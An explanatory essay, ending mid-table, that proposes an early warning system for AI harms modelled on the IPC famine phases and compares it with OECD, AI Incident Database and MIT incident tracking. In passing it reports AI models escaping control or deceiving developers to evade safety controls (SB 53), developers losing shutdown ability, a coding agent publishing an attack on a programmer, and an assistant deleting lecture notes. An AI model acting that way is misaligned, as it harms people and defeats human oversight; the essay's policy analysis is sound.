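# An early warning system for AI harms modelled on famine classification

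## What famine classification and AI incident monitoring each do

Famine classification sorts areas, and the people who live in them, into agreed levels of food insecurity so that governments and aid agencies can compare crises and prepare for the next one. AI incident monitoring collects reports of events in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it. Both try to track harm across many countries with incomplete information. Famine analysts produce a statement about a population, such as that a district is in an emergency now and will probably be worse off from March to June, while editors of incident databases produce a list of events.

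Analysts running an early warning system for AI harms modelled on famine classification would also have to assess populations. They might, for example, estimate how severe voice-cloning phone fraud is among pensioners in one country this quarter, and how severe it will probably be next quarter. No organisation appears to publish such estimates.

### Two famine systems, one scale

Famine analysts share a scale called the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, or IPC. It started in Somalia in 2004, at a unit of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), where Nicholas Haan led the work. A second version of its manual made it global in 2012. The IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021) says the scale is needed because, without a common way to describe crises, early warnings are ambiguous and can go unheeded. Analysts work with rainfall records, food prices, harvest surveys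 and measurements of malnourished children, each with its own units and specialists. The IPC lets them state their conclusions in the same terms, so readers can compare Somalia with Mozambique, or this year with last year.

The IPC is owned by a partnership whose steering committee had fifteen member organisations when the 2021 manual came out. Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues (2026) count sixteen in *Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action*. Members include UN agencies such as FAO, the World Food Programme and UNICEF, charities such as Oxfam and Save the Children, and regional intergovernmental bodies in Africa and Central America. A support unit at FAO writes the protocols, trains analysts and oversees quality. The manual lists the European Union as a funding partner, and the aid news outlet Devex reports that the IPC does not rely on money from the US Agency for International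 Development (USAID). The partners mostly supply their own staff in each country, and the IPC acknowledges that what they can afford varies by location.

The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) is nineteen years older. USAID set it up in 1985, after famines in East and West Africa, to get earlier warning of future ones. The US government alone pays for it. Michigan Public (2025) reported from federal records that the contract cost USAID about $64 million in 2024. In 2025, a review of US foreign aid shut the network down for months. The State Department took over from USAID on 1 July that year, according to USGS's *Early Warning System for Food Security*. Contractors, including Chemonics and the American Institutes for Research, do much of the work alongside US science agencies such as NASA. *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (Bouscaren, 2026)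 reports that FEWS NET stopped posting data on Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen in the summer of 2026 and then said it would start again in September.

FEWS NET helped to design the IPC, belongs to its steering committee and publishes on its scale, but they differ in who has to agree on a classification. An IPC classification needs the consensus of a technical working group, made up of analysts from the country's government, UN agencies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs), who plan each analysis and carry it out with other experts. FEWS NET's own analysts decide its classifications. The IPC calls such work "IPC-compatible", meaning that an organisation followed the rules for evidence and classification but not the ones for building consensus, and says so in a disclaimer. FEWS NET's *What is the IPC?* explains that an organisation might prefer this route because of timing, urgency or a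 need for independence. The drawback is that the organisation can publish its map without having to persuade any other agency.

Their methods also differ. According to Seyffer and colleagues, FEWS NET forecasts the causes of hunger (rain, prices, conflict, harvests) and works out the consequences, while an IPC group weighs the evidence on present conditions and judges whether they will improve or get worse.

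Both use the same five phases:

- **Phase 1, Minimal:** households meet their essential needs without resorting to unusual or unsustainable measures.
- **Phase 2, Stressed:** households have just enough food but cannot afford some other essentials.
- **Phase 3, Crisis:** households go short of food, or avoid it only by using up what they live from, such as livestock or tools.
- **Phase 4, Emergency:** households face large food gaps, with very high malnutrition and excess deaths, or hold these off only by desperate measures.
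- **Phase 5, Famine:** households have an extreme lack of food even after trying everything, and starvation and death are evident.

The IPC assigns an area the worst phase that at least a fifth of its people have reached, so a district in Phase 3 can contain some households in Phase 5. The IPC uses "Catastrophe" for those households and reserves "Famine" for areas, which must also meet thresholds for malnutrition and deaths. These phases measure acute food insecurity, which threatens lives or livelihoods at a given time. The IPC has a separate four-level scale for chronic food insecurity, which persists for structural reasons and calls for a different response.

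### From data to a published map

The IPC technical working group starts by planning the year's analyses around the seasons and the dates when decision-makers need figures. For each analysis, it then sets the areas to cover, the units to classify (usually districts) and the months for which the result will hold.

Next the group gathers existing evidence, because the IPC collects no data of its own. The group finds household surveys, market prices, nutrition surveys and mortality figures, re-analyses them where necessary, scores each for reliability and enters them in worksheets. This can take a week or a few months.

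The classification happens in a workshop that typically lasts a week. Analysts compare the evidence with a reference table that describes each phase, and debate the indicators that conflict, as they often do. They agree on a phase for each area and estimate how many people are in each phase, then do a similar exercise for a future period. Then they draft the report, assess their own work with a standard checklist, ask for an outside review if they need one, and present the findings to decision-makers. The public gets a map coloured by phase, a population table and an account of the main causes and of the risks to watch. The cycle usually lasts one to three months, excluding planning. A classification does not oblige anyone to send food, and the IPC treats that decision as a separate process.

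FEWS NET publishes on a more regular schedule, with three or four outlooks a year, in recent years usually in February, June and October. Each contains a map of current conditions and two projection maps, which together cover eight months. FEWS NET also projects totals. One 2026 brief projected, seven months ahead, that 115 to 125 million people in the countries it covers, or about 12% of their population, would need urgent food assistance in December 2026. Because the projection names a month and a range, it can be checked later. Seyffer and colleagues list several studies that compare FEWS NET's projections with its later assessments, but they know of none before their own that also tested the IPC's projections.

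### How organisations record AI incidents

AI monitoring has a common vocabulary too, though a newer one. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, published it in May 2024. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, start from whether harm has happened or only might. In an AI *incident*, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. Four kinds of harm count:

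- injury or damage to health, mental health included;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- damage to property, communities or the environment.

A *serious incident* involves a death or a serious harm of one of these kinds (for infrastructure, the disruption must also be irreversible). A *disaster* is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society so badly that it may struggle or fail to cope using its own resources. A *hazard* is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, and a *serious hazard* could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

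These terms are defined less precisely than the famine phases, though they resemble a severity scale. Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction decide what "serious" means, and they attach no figure to any level. They allow small incidents to accumulate into a serious one but don't specify how many it takes. "Hazard" is especially broad. It covers past near misses as well as harms that may arrive years from now, and it specifies no period or probability. Labelling something a hazard is therefore not a projection in the famine sense, because no later observation could show the label to be wrong.

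In early 2025 the OECD turned the vocabulary into a reporting form. For *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 candidate criteria from four existing schemes, including one for product recalls. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the four schemes and added nineteen that supplied missing information. The 29 criteria fall under eight headings, including the details of the harm and the task the AI system was performing. Governments can use them in voluntary schemes or reporting laws.

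Only seven of the 29 fields on the OECD form are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the event, the submitter's identity, supporting material, severity and type of harm. For severity, the submitter picks from hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster and "other". The date, the country, the system's name, the number of people affected and the breadth of deployment are all optional. Breadth of deployment is the form's closest measure of how many people use the system. An IPC working group settles the area and the months before it weighs any evidence, and it cannot finish without a population estimate. The OECD's mandatory fields may be enough to describe an event, but they are not enough to classify a population. Perset and colleagues do leave room for national schemes to require more.

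Three public collections matter most for the comparison, and they overlap. The AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, indexes harms and near harms from AI systems in use. Members of the public and experts submit reports, which human editors review before giving each incident a number. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the batch for May to July 2026 added 148 incidents, bringing the numbering to 1618. Scams and impersonation made up the largest group, with 27. Another 25 concerned political manipulation, 19 concerned errors such as invented citations in court filings, and 18 involved robots, robotaxis and other machines in the physical world. Not all of these incidents happened in those months, as one entry concerns earthquake alerts that failed in February 2023, and Atherton warns against reading the batch's clusters as frequencies.

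The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger, with about 18,935 incidents and hazards in mid-November 2026, and almost entirely automatic. As the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process, a commercial news service, Event Registry, goes through more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, then do the sorting:

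1. A small model discards the events that seem irrelevant.
2. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The models label the individual articles as well, and where these disagree with the label for the event, the most common label wins.
4. Another model writes the summary and fills in details such as the country and the type of harm, and then checks whether the event duplicates an earlier entry.

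The OECD's AI incident monitor processes roughly 1,000 AI-related events each day. The OECD gives two different figures for how many of these it identifies as incidents or hazards, around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. As of September 2025, it was still developing a way for people to submit incidents themselves.

Each entry in the monitor adds one to the total, whether it is listed as an incident or a hazard. The entries for two days in November 2026 include both kinds. One, listed as an incident, records that Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which the professor later recovered. Another, listed as a hazard, reports a German official's forecast that the country may lose around 800,000 jobs to AI over fifteen years.

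The third collection, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, builds on the first. It uses a language model to classify 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by risk, cause and severity of harm, and adds no new incidents. The team has spot-checked the model's labels but has not yet completed a systematic validation study.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combines the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and a third public database, AIAAIC, to count separate incidents. It keeps only the OECD entries in which harm had actually occurred and removes duplicates, which leaves 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Of these, 6,129 came from the OECD monitor, about a third of the total shown on the monitor's front page. The combined count is better than any single database offers, but it still depends on what journalists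 reported and editors picked up.

The table sets the two practices side by side.

| | Famine classification | AI incident monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| What receives a label | Areas, with an estimate of the people in each phase | Single events |
| Who decides | A multi-agency working group (IPC) or one network's analysts (FEWS NET) | Human editors (AI Incident Database) or language models (OECD monitor, MIT tracker) |
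| How often | Two or three times a year for the IPC in Somalia; three or four times for FEWS NET | Daily for the OECD monitor; as editors work through reports for the AI Incident Database |
| Projection of the future | A phase for named months, up to about six months ahead (IPC) or eight (FEWS NET) | None |
| Check on accuracy | Researchers compare projections with later assessments | Spot-checks of labels at MIT; no projections to test |

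The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) comes closest to trend analysis on the AI side. It sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A theme's share may rise because there is more harm or only because newspapers are covering it more.

Nobody appears to have published a design for AI monitoring modelled on famine classification. People who work on AI incidents have usually looked to engineering. The AI Incident Database's site compares it to databases in aviation and computer security, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries. Its questions about reporting cover which events people must report, what to do with near misses, and whether a regulator should run the system. These questions are more useful for a plane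 crash, which has a date, a place and a wreck to examine, than for a harm that thousands of people suffer a little at a time, where the hard part is judging the overall severity. The one visible borrowing from humanitarian work is the OECD's definition of a disaster, which Perset and Aranda based on those of the UN's disaster risk office and the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation. Their definition includes the idea of a society that can no longer cope, but has no graded phases below that point and no procedure for deciding when a society has reached it.

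## Severity phases and their thresholds

The IPC has five graded phases and a procedure for choosing between them. Analysts start from a reference table with the phases across the top and more than a dozen measures of hunger and its effects down the side. Each cell gives the range of values to expect for that measure in that phase.

### From mixed indicators to one phase

Five of the rows are enough to show how the IPC table works.

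| Measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 | Phase 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household Hunger Scale (0 to 6) | 0 | 1 | 2–3 | 4 | 5–6 |
| Reduced Coping Strategies Index | 0–3 | 4–18 | 19 or more | 19 or more | 19 or more |
| Most severe coping in the past 30 days | None | Stress | Crisis | Emergency | Almost nothing left to try |
| Young children with acute malnutrition (weight for height) | Under 5% | 5–9.9% | 10–14.9% | 15–29.9% | 30% or more |
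| Deaths per 10,000 people a day | Under 0.5 | Under 0.5 | 0.5–0.99 | 1–1.99 | 2 or more |

The first three rows come from interviews with households, while the last two describe a whole area. Surveyors ask whether the family had trouble getting food in the past month, how often in the past week it did things like cutting portions, and what it sold or used up to keep eating. Eating seed saved for planting or selling the last female animal counts as crisis or emergency coping.

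Analysts weight the rows differently, basing the classification mainly on food consumption and coping. They use malnutrition and deaths only to support or question that classification, because both have causes other than hunger. If a disease outbreak explains why children are thin, the IPC tells analysts to leave out the malnutrition data. They also leave out deaths from injuries, so battle deaths alone cannot move a district into a worse phase.

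No single indicator is enough to determine the phase. The coping index reaches 19 in Phase 3 but doesn't distinguish that phase from Phases 4 and 5. Two standard measures of malnutrition, weight for height and upper-arm circumference, usually agree only about 40–50% of the time. The IPC therefore asks analysts to weigh all the evidence together, which it calls convergence of evidence, and to record what contradicts their conclusion as well as what supports it.

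Analysts in Tete, Mozambique, had to weigh conflicting evidence in 2016. A survey found that 44% of households had a poor Food Consumption Score, which measures how varied a family's meals were over a week. A poor score points to Phase 4 or 5, so on that figure alone Tete was in an emergency. But the analysts knew that 13% of households there score poorly even in a normal year, and that a family can get a poor score while eating cereals and vegetables every day. The evidence on coping was also less alarming, with about 33% of households using crisis or emergency strategies and fewer than 10% using emergency ones. The evidence on causes didn't point to Phase 4 either, and the analysts settled on Phase 3.

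This leaves a lot to judgement, and two competent groups could read the Tete figures differently. But a fixed formula would have classified Tete as an emergency because of the local diet.

### The 20% rule

The IPC assigns a district the worst phase that at least 20% of its people have reached, counting people in worse phases towards the 20%. In symbols, if *p*₁ to *p*₅ are the shares of people in phases 1 to 5, the district's phase is the largest *k* for which *p*ₖ + … + *p*₅ is at least 20%.

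Take a district of 200,000 people with 40% in Phase 1, 25% in Phase 2, 20% in Phase 3, 13% in Phase 4 and 2% in Phase 5. The analyst adds up from the worst end:

1. Phase 5 holds 2%, which is too few.
2. Phase 4 or worse holds 15%, still too few.
3. Phase 3 or worse holds 35%, so the district is in Phase 3.

The share for each phase includes people in worse phases, which can change a district's classification. Suppose the shares in Phases 1 to 5, counted separately, were 40, 25, 18, 15 and 2%. No phase above the second reaches 20% by itself, so a rule that looked at each phase separately would put the district in Phase 2, although 35% of its people are in crisis or worse.

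The rule throws away a lot of information. A district with 79% of its people in Phase 1 and 21% in Phase 3 gets the same colour on the map as one with 81% in Phase 3 and 19% in Phase 4. Everybody in the second district needs urgent help, compared with about a fifth of the people in the first, so the population table has to go with the map. In the worked example, a map that shows only Phase 3 does not show the 4,000 people in Phase 5.

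The 20% threshold is arbitrary, and small changes near it have large effects. If another 5% of the people in the example moved from Phase 3 to Phase 4, the whole district would be classified as an emergency. This gives analysts a reason to hesitate near the threshold, and researchers have found assessments clustered just below it.

### Famine, and what the phases are for

For famine, the IPC adds three fixed thresholds, and an area has to meet all of them. The IPC (2024) lists them in a fact sheet:

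- at least 20% of households have an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished;
- at least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day, from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease.

In a district of 100,000 people, the famine threshold for deaths is 20 a day, or about 600 a month. In Phases 1 and 2, deaths should stay below 5 a day. If the evidence is clear for only two of the three famine thresholds, analysts can still classify a famine "with reasonable evidence", provided they judge that the area has probably crossed the third as well. That label indicates less certainty than "with solid evidence", but the same severity.

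Areas rarely meet all three thresholds for famine. In October 2024 the IPC counted four famines in the previous fifteen years: Somalia in 2011, South Sudan in 2017 and 2020, and Sudan in 2024. It also acknowledges that many people will have died by the time anyone declares a famine. Hunger usually affects what people eat first, then their weight, then the death rate. A threshold based on deaths is therefore met last, so Phases 3 and 4 matter more for early warning.

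The IPC attaches a type of response to each phase. In Phase 1 the priority is to build resilience and reduce the risk of disasters. Phase 2 adds the protection of livelihoods. From Phase 3 the need is urgent, and the aim is to fill gaps in food while people still have their animals and tools. In Phase 4 the aim is to save lives as well as livelihoods, and in Phase 5 it is to prevent mass death and total collapse. A government can use the phase to judge roughly what sort of problem it has, and the number of people in each phase to plan how much of each sort of help it needs. Choosing between, say, cash and grain takes a separate analysis.

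A good test for any severity scale seems to be whether each level calls for a different response. Most AI scales would not easily meet it.

### How AI scales grade severity

Death is the only clear threshold in the OECD's tiers: any AI incident that kills someone is serious. Perset and Aranda leave the other thresholds to each jurisdiction and group very different harms under a few headings. They count psychological harm as harm to health, disinformation as a breach of rights, and financial loss as harm to property. "Serious" therefore has to cover a mental breakdown, a smear campaign and an emptied bank account, with no guidance on how bad each must be.

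California's SB 53, a September 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, sets numerical thresholds. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The law also lists the kinds of incident that count, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

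Developers must report "critical safety incidents", some of which have a much lower threshold than these figures. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or loss of control of a model counts if it results in any death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls counts even if no one is hurt, provided the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

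The law's definition of catastrophic risk requires a "single incident", so a wave of 100,000 small frauds could cost $2 billion and never meet it. The law also uses absolute numbers where the IPC uses shares and rates. Fifty deaths count the same in a village as in a country of 300 million, which makes sense for a catastrophe, but an absolute count is a poor measure of how badly off a population is.

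The MIT AI Risk Initiative has the most detailed scale. Its tracker rates each incident on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, in 13 categories of harm. Ten of these come from an earlier taxonomy and include physical harm, financial loss, privacy and harm to democratic norms. The team added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation. An incident can score in several categories. The scale rates single incidents, and the team warns that it misses diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as job losses.

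The categories are separate because each level measures severity only by the standards of its own category. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, which describes a version with ten categories, does not claim that a level means the same thing across them. Level 4 is severe for both privacy and physical harm, but the two are not necessarily equally severe.

An older scale on the AI Incident Database used a single rating for different kinds of harm. "Severe" could mean that a small number of people died, that something significantly disrupted civil liberties across a region, or that either of these nearly happened. Using the scale meant treating all of these as equally bad. MIT's approach avoids that assumption, but it gives no overall level for an incident that causes several kinds of harm.

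### Eight criteria and ten incidents

A 2026 project ran into exactly this problem. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, set out a framework for deciding when one country's AI incident needs help or attention from others. Francesca Gomez led the research team at Arcadia Impact, which runs a programme on AI governance, and Caio Machado is at The Future Society, a policy organisation. Their framework is a flowchart with eight criteria, which an assessor goes through in order:

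1. **Cause.** Was AI a causal factor? If the answer is uncertain, the incident stays in while someone investigates.
2. **Scope.** Do the rules exclude this area, as some laws exclude military uses?
3. **Immediate triggers.** Did a model give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken the weights of a dangerous model? Has the developer lost the ability to shut a system down? Any "yes" means escalation straight away, even if nobody has yet come to harm.
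4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with others in the past 30 to 90 days? If so, the assessor treats the group as one.
5. **Harm.** Does the harm fall into one of MIT's ten original categories, and does it reach level 4 or 5 in any of them?
6. **Spread.** Does the harm cross borders, or is it spreading in a way that needs action abroad?
7. **Permanence.** Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others?
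8. **Near miss.** Did something narrowly fail to happen that could happen with other systems?

Cause and scope determine only whether an incident qualifies for assessment, and pattern determines only whether the assessor judges it alone or together with other incidents. An incident escalates on the immediate triggers, harm, spread or permanence. A near miss leads at most to an alert. The team then applied the chart to ten documented cases.

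| Case | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate | Level 4 harm to infrastructure |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people, at up to about 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Spread across borders |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users | Escalate | Spread across borders, with deaths |
| Russian military intelligence funded an AI-assisted influence campaign | Escalate | A linked pattern, spreading across borders |
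| The Pravda network of websites seeded AI training data with Russian propaganda | Escalate | Spread, and hard to reverse |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left its database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| A coding agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | Worse could follow elsewhere |
| Police in India broke up an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
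| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI did not warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI was not a cause |

Five cases escalated, two led to alerts and three dropped out. Ten hand-picked cases are useful for finding where the framework fails, but they cannot show how often it would be right. For instance, the team discarded the Israeli case because it was military, although it involved the worst reported harm of the ten and the framework itself proposes no exclusions.

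The Grok and chatbot cases had both led to a public outcry, and regulators in twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations into Grok. Yet by the team's main account, neither case reached level 4 for harm. They escalated only at the next step, because they crossed borders. A similar harm within one country could have failed to escalate.

One reason is that the descriptions of level 4 rely on tangible outcomes, and distress, dependence on a chatbot and loss of dignity have no obvious equivalent of a casualty count. The other is that the harm criterion uses only the highest score in any one category. An incident that scores 3 for toxic content, 3 for rights and 3 for privacy therefore stays below the threshold, while one that scores 4, 1 and 1 crosses it.

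Adding up the scores would not solve this, because a 3 in one category is not equivalent to a 3 in another. A cruder rule might work better, for example that level 3 in three categories counts as level 4 overall. Someone would have to justify the choice of three categories, but the choice would at least be visible. The rule would matter in practice, because reported incidents with moderate or severe harm in several categories almost doubled between 2023 and 2024, by the MIT AI Risk Initiative's count.

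MIT's newer categories should help with both cases, since the version the team used had no categories for psychological harm or the sexual exploitation of children. The team's scale also gave no extra weight to child victims, although nearly 10% of the Grok content recovered by one group of investigators depicted minors. The team's scores varied between parts of its analysis. It put the Grok case at level 3 in one part and at level 4 to 5 in another, and the chatbot case below level 4 in one part and at level 4 in another.

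From all this, Gomez and Machado conclude that current rules, including SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, could miss serious harm because of how they are built. The full analysis identifies four design patterns:

- **Waiting for confirmed harm.** A developer may see that someone has copied its model's weights, but will probably never see what the thief does with them. Under SB 53 the theft alone is not enough.
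- **Judging each incident separately.** One fake image might score 2 or 3. Millions of them are a different kind of event, but no single image triggers anything.
- **Using legal terms as thresholds.** The EU's Act refers to an infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. A court can decide that after months of argument. An engineer on call cannot.
- **Expecting an event.** Some harms have no beginning or end, so there is nothing to report.

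Famine analysts have already dealt with most of these problems. They classify populations, so they do not need to decide how many hungry families count as an incident. Surveyors can measure their thresholds, and the analysts act on Phase 3 without waiting for deaths. Harm without an event is a harder problem, and the two fields handle it differently.

### Harms with no start date

The project uses the term *standing condition* for a continuing harm across a large population that has no clear start, end or single incident and is usually mild for most of those affected. Psychological harm from chatbots is the main example. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Researchers who analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude found a severe potential for "disempowerment", such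 as a distorted picture of reality, in fewer than 1 in 1,000, and mild forms in about 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. These figures cannot show which product is safer, because OpenAI counted users while the researchers counted conversations, and they were looking for different things.

A flowchart designed for events does not work for standing conditions. Chatbots are available almost everywhere, so the harm always crosses borders and the criterion for spread always gives the same result. An assessor can then either escalate the same problem every week until people stop reading the alerts, or decide that the problem is normal and stop checking it.

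The team's solution comes from finance. Banks always lose some money to fraud, and they don't report each stolen card to a regulator. They compare losses with a baseline and escalate when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. For AI, Gomez and Machado want agreed baselines for harms such as sexual deepfakes and psychological harm, and a rate or size of change that triggers escalation. Companies would first have to agree on what to count, then measure it continuously, and only then set tolerances.

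A trigger based on change would work well for sudden deterioration. If signs of mania among users doubled within a month of a new model's release, someone should be alerted. But if the baseline is today's level, a harm that is already unacceptable can continue indefinitely without setting off the trigger. Companies would also have a reason to set their baselines high.

The IPC classifies the level of acute food insecurity, whatever the cause and however long it lasts. A district that has been in Phase 4 for three years is still in Phase 4 on the next map if its people still need help to survive. The IPC also uses change as supporting evidence. For example, a death rate more than twice the local reference points to Phase 4, even if the absolute rate would indicate a lower phase.

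An early warning system for AI harms would probably need both phases, to describe how bad things are, and tolerances, to show when analysts should look again before the next scheduled assessment.

### An illustrative phase table

AI-made sexual images of people who did not consent are a reasonable harm to try this on, because they have identifiable victims and a survey could ask about them. The table below is an illustration with invented thresholds, and no organisation uses it. It covers the adults of one country over three months. Like the famine system, it describes people first and then gives the country the worst phase whose threshold is met.

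| Phase | A person in this phase | The country meets the threshold when | Type of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimal | Has not been a target and has changed nothing because of the risk | It meets no threshold below | Routine prevention |
| 2. Stressed | Has taken photos down or left a platform because of the risk | 5% of adults are in Phase 2 or worse | Safer settings and public advice |
| 3. Crisis | Is shown in an image that others have seen, but can get it removed | 1 in 1,000 are in Phase 3 or worse | Faster removal and support for victims |
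| 4. Emergency | Faces images that keep coming back, or threats and blackmail, and has missed work or needed medical care | 1 in 10,000 are in Phase 4 or worse | Emergency orders to platforms and toolmakers, and more police |
| 5. Catastrophe | Has suffered grave, lasting harm, such as a suicide attempt or the loss of a home, after every attempt at removal failed | 1 in 100,000 are in Phase 5 | Suspension of the tools responsible, and crisis care |

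Phase 2 takes from the IPC the idea that avoiding a harm can itself do damage, which AI incident databases have no way to record. Under the IPC, a family that avoids hunger by selling its tools does not count as food secure. Similarly, a woman who avoids abuse by leaving the internet has suffered a loss, even though there is no incident for a newspaper to report.

The 20% rule from famine classification does not suit AI harms, because a fifth of all adults would have to appear in fake sexual images before the country moved above Phase 2. The table therefore has a different threshold for each phase.

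Suppose the country has 10 million adults. A survey finds 600,000 in Phase 2 or worse, 8,000 in Phase 3 or worse, 1,200 in Phase 4 or worse and 50 in Phase 5. The thresholds for these groups are 500,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 people. The country meets the thresholds for Phases 2 and 4 but not those for Phases 3 and 5, so it is in Phase 4. Under the IPC's rule, an area cannot qualify for Phase 4 without also qualifying for Phase 3, because an area with 20% of its people in Phase 4 or worse must also have at least 20% in Phase 3 or worse.

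If the designers had set the Phase 4 threshold at 1 in 5,000, or 2,000 people, the same survey would put the country in Phase 2. The response would then be public advice instead of emergency orders, and no evidence can settle which threshold is right.

Several other entries in the table are value judgements as well:

- **What counts as being harmed.** Someone whose image a stranger made and never showed to anyone is not in Phase 3 here. People who think that making the image is itself the wrong would put them there.
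- **Which experience is worse.** The table ranks a woman who has left public life online below one whose image a few colleagues saw briefly. Some women would rank them the other way.
- **Whose rate it is.** The victims are overwhelmingly women. If the analysts counted only women, the 8,000 people in Phase 3 or worse would be about 1 in 625, and the country would meet that threshold after all.
- **Who belongs in the table.** It leaves out children, because many people, and the law in many countries, regard even one such image of a child as grave. A table for children would need much lower thresholds, or none.

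Researchers can gather evidence on other parts, such as how many people are in each group, how often removal works and how long the distress lasts. They could also find out whether people in Phase 3 tend to end up in Phase 4. If they do, that would be a good reason to act sooner.

The famine thresholds also involve value judgements, but biology constrains them. People need about 2,100 kilocalories a day, and a population that gets far less will lose weight and then start to die. Sexual deepfakes and most other AI harms have no comparable physical basis for setting thresholds, so theirs would depend much more on who was in the group that set them.

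### One scale or several

The IPC uses separate scales even for hunger and malnutrition. It has five phases of acute food insecurity, four levels of chronic food insecurity, and a scale for acute malnutrition that runs from "acceptable" to "extremely critical" depending on the share of people who are malnourished. As FEWS NET points out, a place can have high malnutrition without acute food insecurity, for example because of disease. A single scale would either understate the malnutrition there or overstate the food insecurity. The scales also inform different decisions. The acute food insecurity scale guides action that should produce results within a year, and the chronic one guides longer-term work. But the scales all rely on the same kind of working group and similar rules for evidence.

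Fraud, psychological harm and loss of control have less in common with one another than hunger and malnutrition do. Fraud would probably fit the famine model best. Analysts could ask what share of households had lost money to AI-assisted scams, and whether those households had sold possessions, borrowed or gone without essentials as a result. Much of the IPC's approach to coping would apply directly.

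Psychological harm might need two scales, just as famine classification has separate scales for acute and chronic hunger. A sudden rise in crises after a product change calls for a quick fix to the product, while slowly growing dependence among millions of people calls for research, design standards and perhaps health services. Clinicians and companies have not agreed on what to measure, and they would have to before anyone could build either scale.

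Population phases make little sense for loss of control, because there is no distribution of people from mildly to severely affected to which a threshold such as 20% could apply. The worry is an event that has not happened on a large scale and might leave little time to respond if it did. The immediate triggers in the Gomez and Machado framework seem closer to what is needed. They are a short list of observable conditions, such as a developer being unable to shut its system down, and any one of them is enough for escalation. SB 53's clause on deceptive models works in a similar way.

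One scale can cover every kind of harm. For each of 24 AI risks, MIT FutureTech's *Severity Likelihood Heatmap* asked experts to divide 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was in 2025–2030. This makes very different risks quick to compare. But each expert has to decide privately how a loss of trust in elections compares with a number of deaths, and the average doesn't show how they did so.

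Separate scales could still share phase numbers if each number stood for a level of urgency. Phase 4 for fraud and Phase 4 for psychological harm might both mean that a government should act within weeks. A minister could then compare their urgency without anyone having to say how many emptied bank accounts equal one suicide. But if both were in Phase 4 and the minister had money to address only one, the phases would not help the minister choose.

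## Evidence and who holds it

The IPC assigns each district a phase based on how bad conditions are, and publishes an evidence level alongside it to show how much data the analysts had. Thin evidence doesn't move a district to a milder phase, so two districts can both be in Phase 4 when analysts have two good surveys for one and little more than a phone poll for the other.

### How the IPC grades evidence

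Analysts first score each piece of evidence for reliability. Under the IPC's rules, the score depends on whether the method was sound and whether the data describe present conditions.

| | Timing good | Timing limited |
|---|---|---|
| **Method good** | R2 | R1+ |
| **Method limited** | R1+ | R1− |

For a household survey, a good method means a random sample of at least 150 households, or at least 25 clusters of neighbouring households. A phone survey also needs 150 households, in a place where more than 75% of households own a working phone. Good timing means the interviews took place in the season under analysis, since a family may eat worse before the harvest than after it. Evidence weaker than R1 is rated R0, which can support a conclusion but normally doesn't count towards the minimum.

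The smallest survey that scores R1 has 90 interviews in five clusters. The IPC gets this number from a standard formula for sample size:

*n* ≥ *d* × *Z*² × *P*(1 − *P*) / *D*²

*P* is the share the surveyors expect to find, set at 20% because of the 20% rule. *D* is the margin of error, 8.5 percentage points. *Z* is 1.65, for 90% confidence, and *d* is 1.5, to allow for neighbours resembling each other. The result is about 90. If such a survey finds 20% of households in crisis, the true share could easily be 12% or 28%, and the threshold for Phase 3 lies between them. The IPC therefore wants several pieces of evidence when any of them scores only R1.

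Scoring evidence still takes judgement. The IPC's manual lists field trip reports as an example of R0, but a worked example on the next page rates an Oxfam officer's report of a two-day field trip R1+.

The scores then determine the evidence level. Analysts count direct evidence, meaning measurements of food consumption or changes in livelihoods, separately from other evidence.

| Evidence level | Direct evidence | Other evidence, at least R1 |
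|---|---|---|
| 1. Acceptable | One piece at R1+ | Four pieces |
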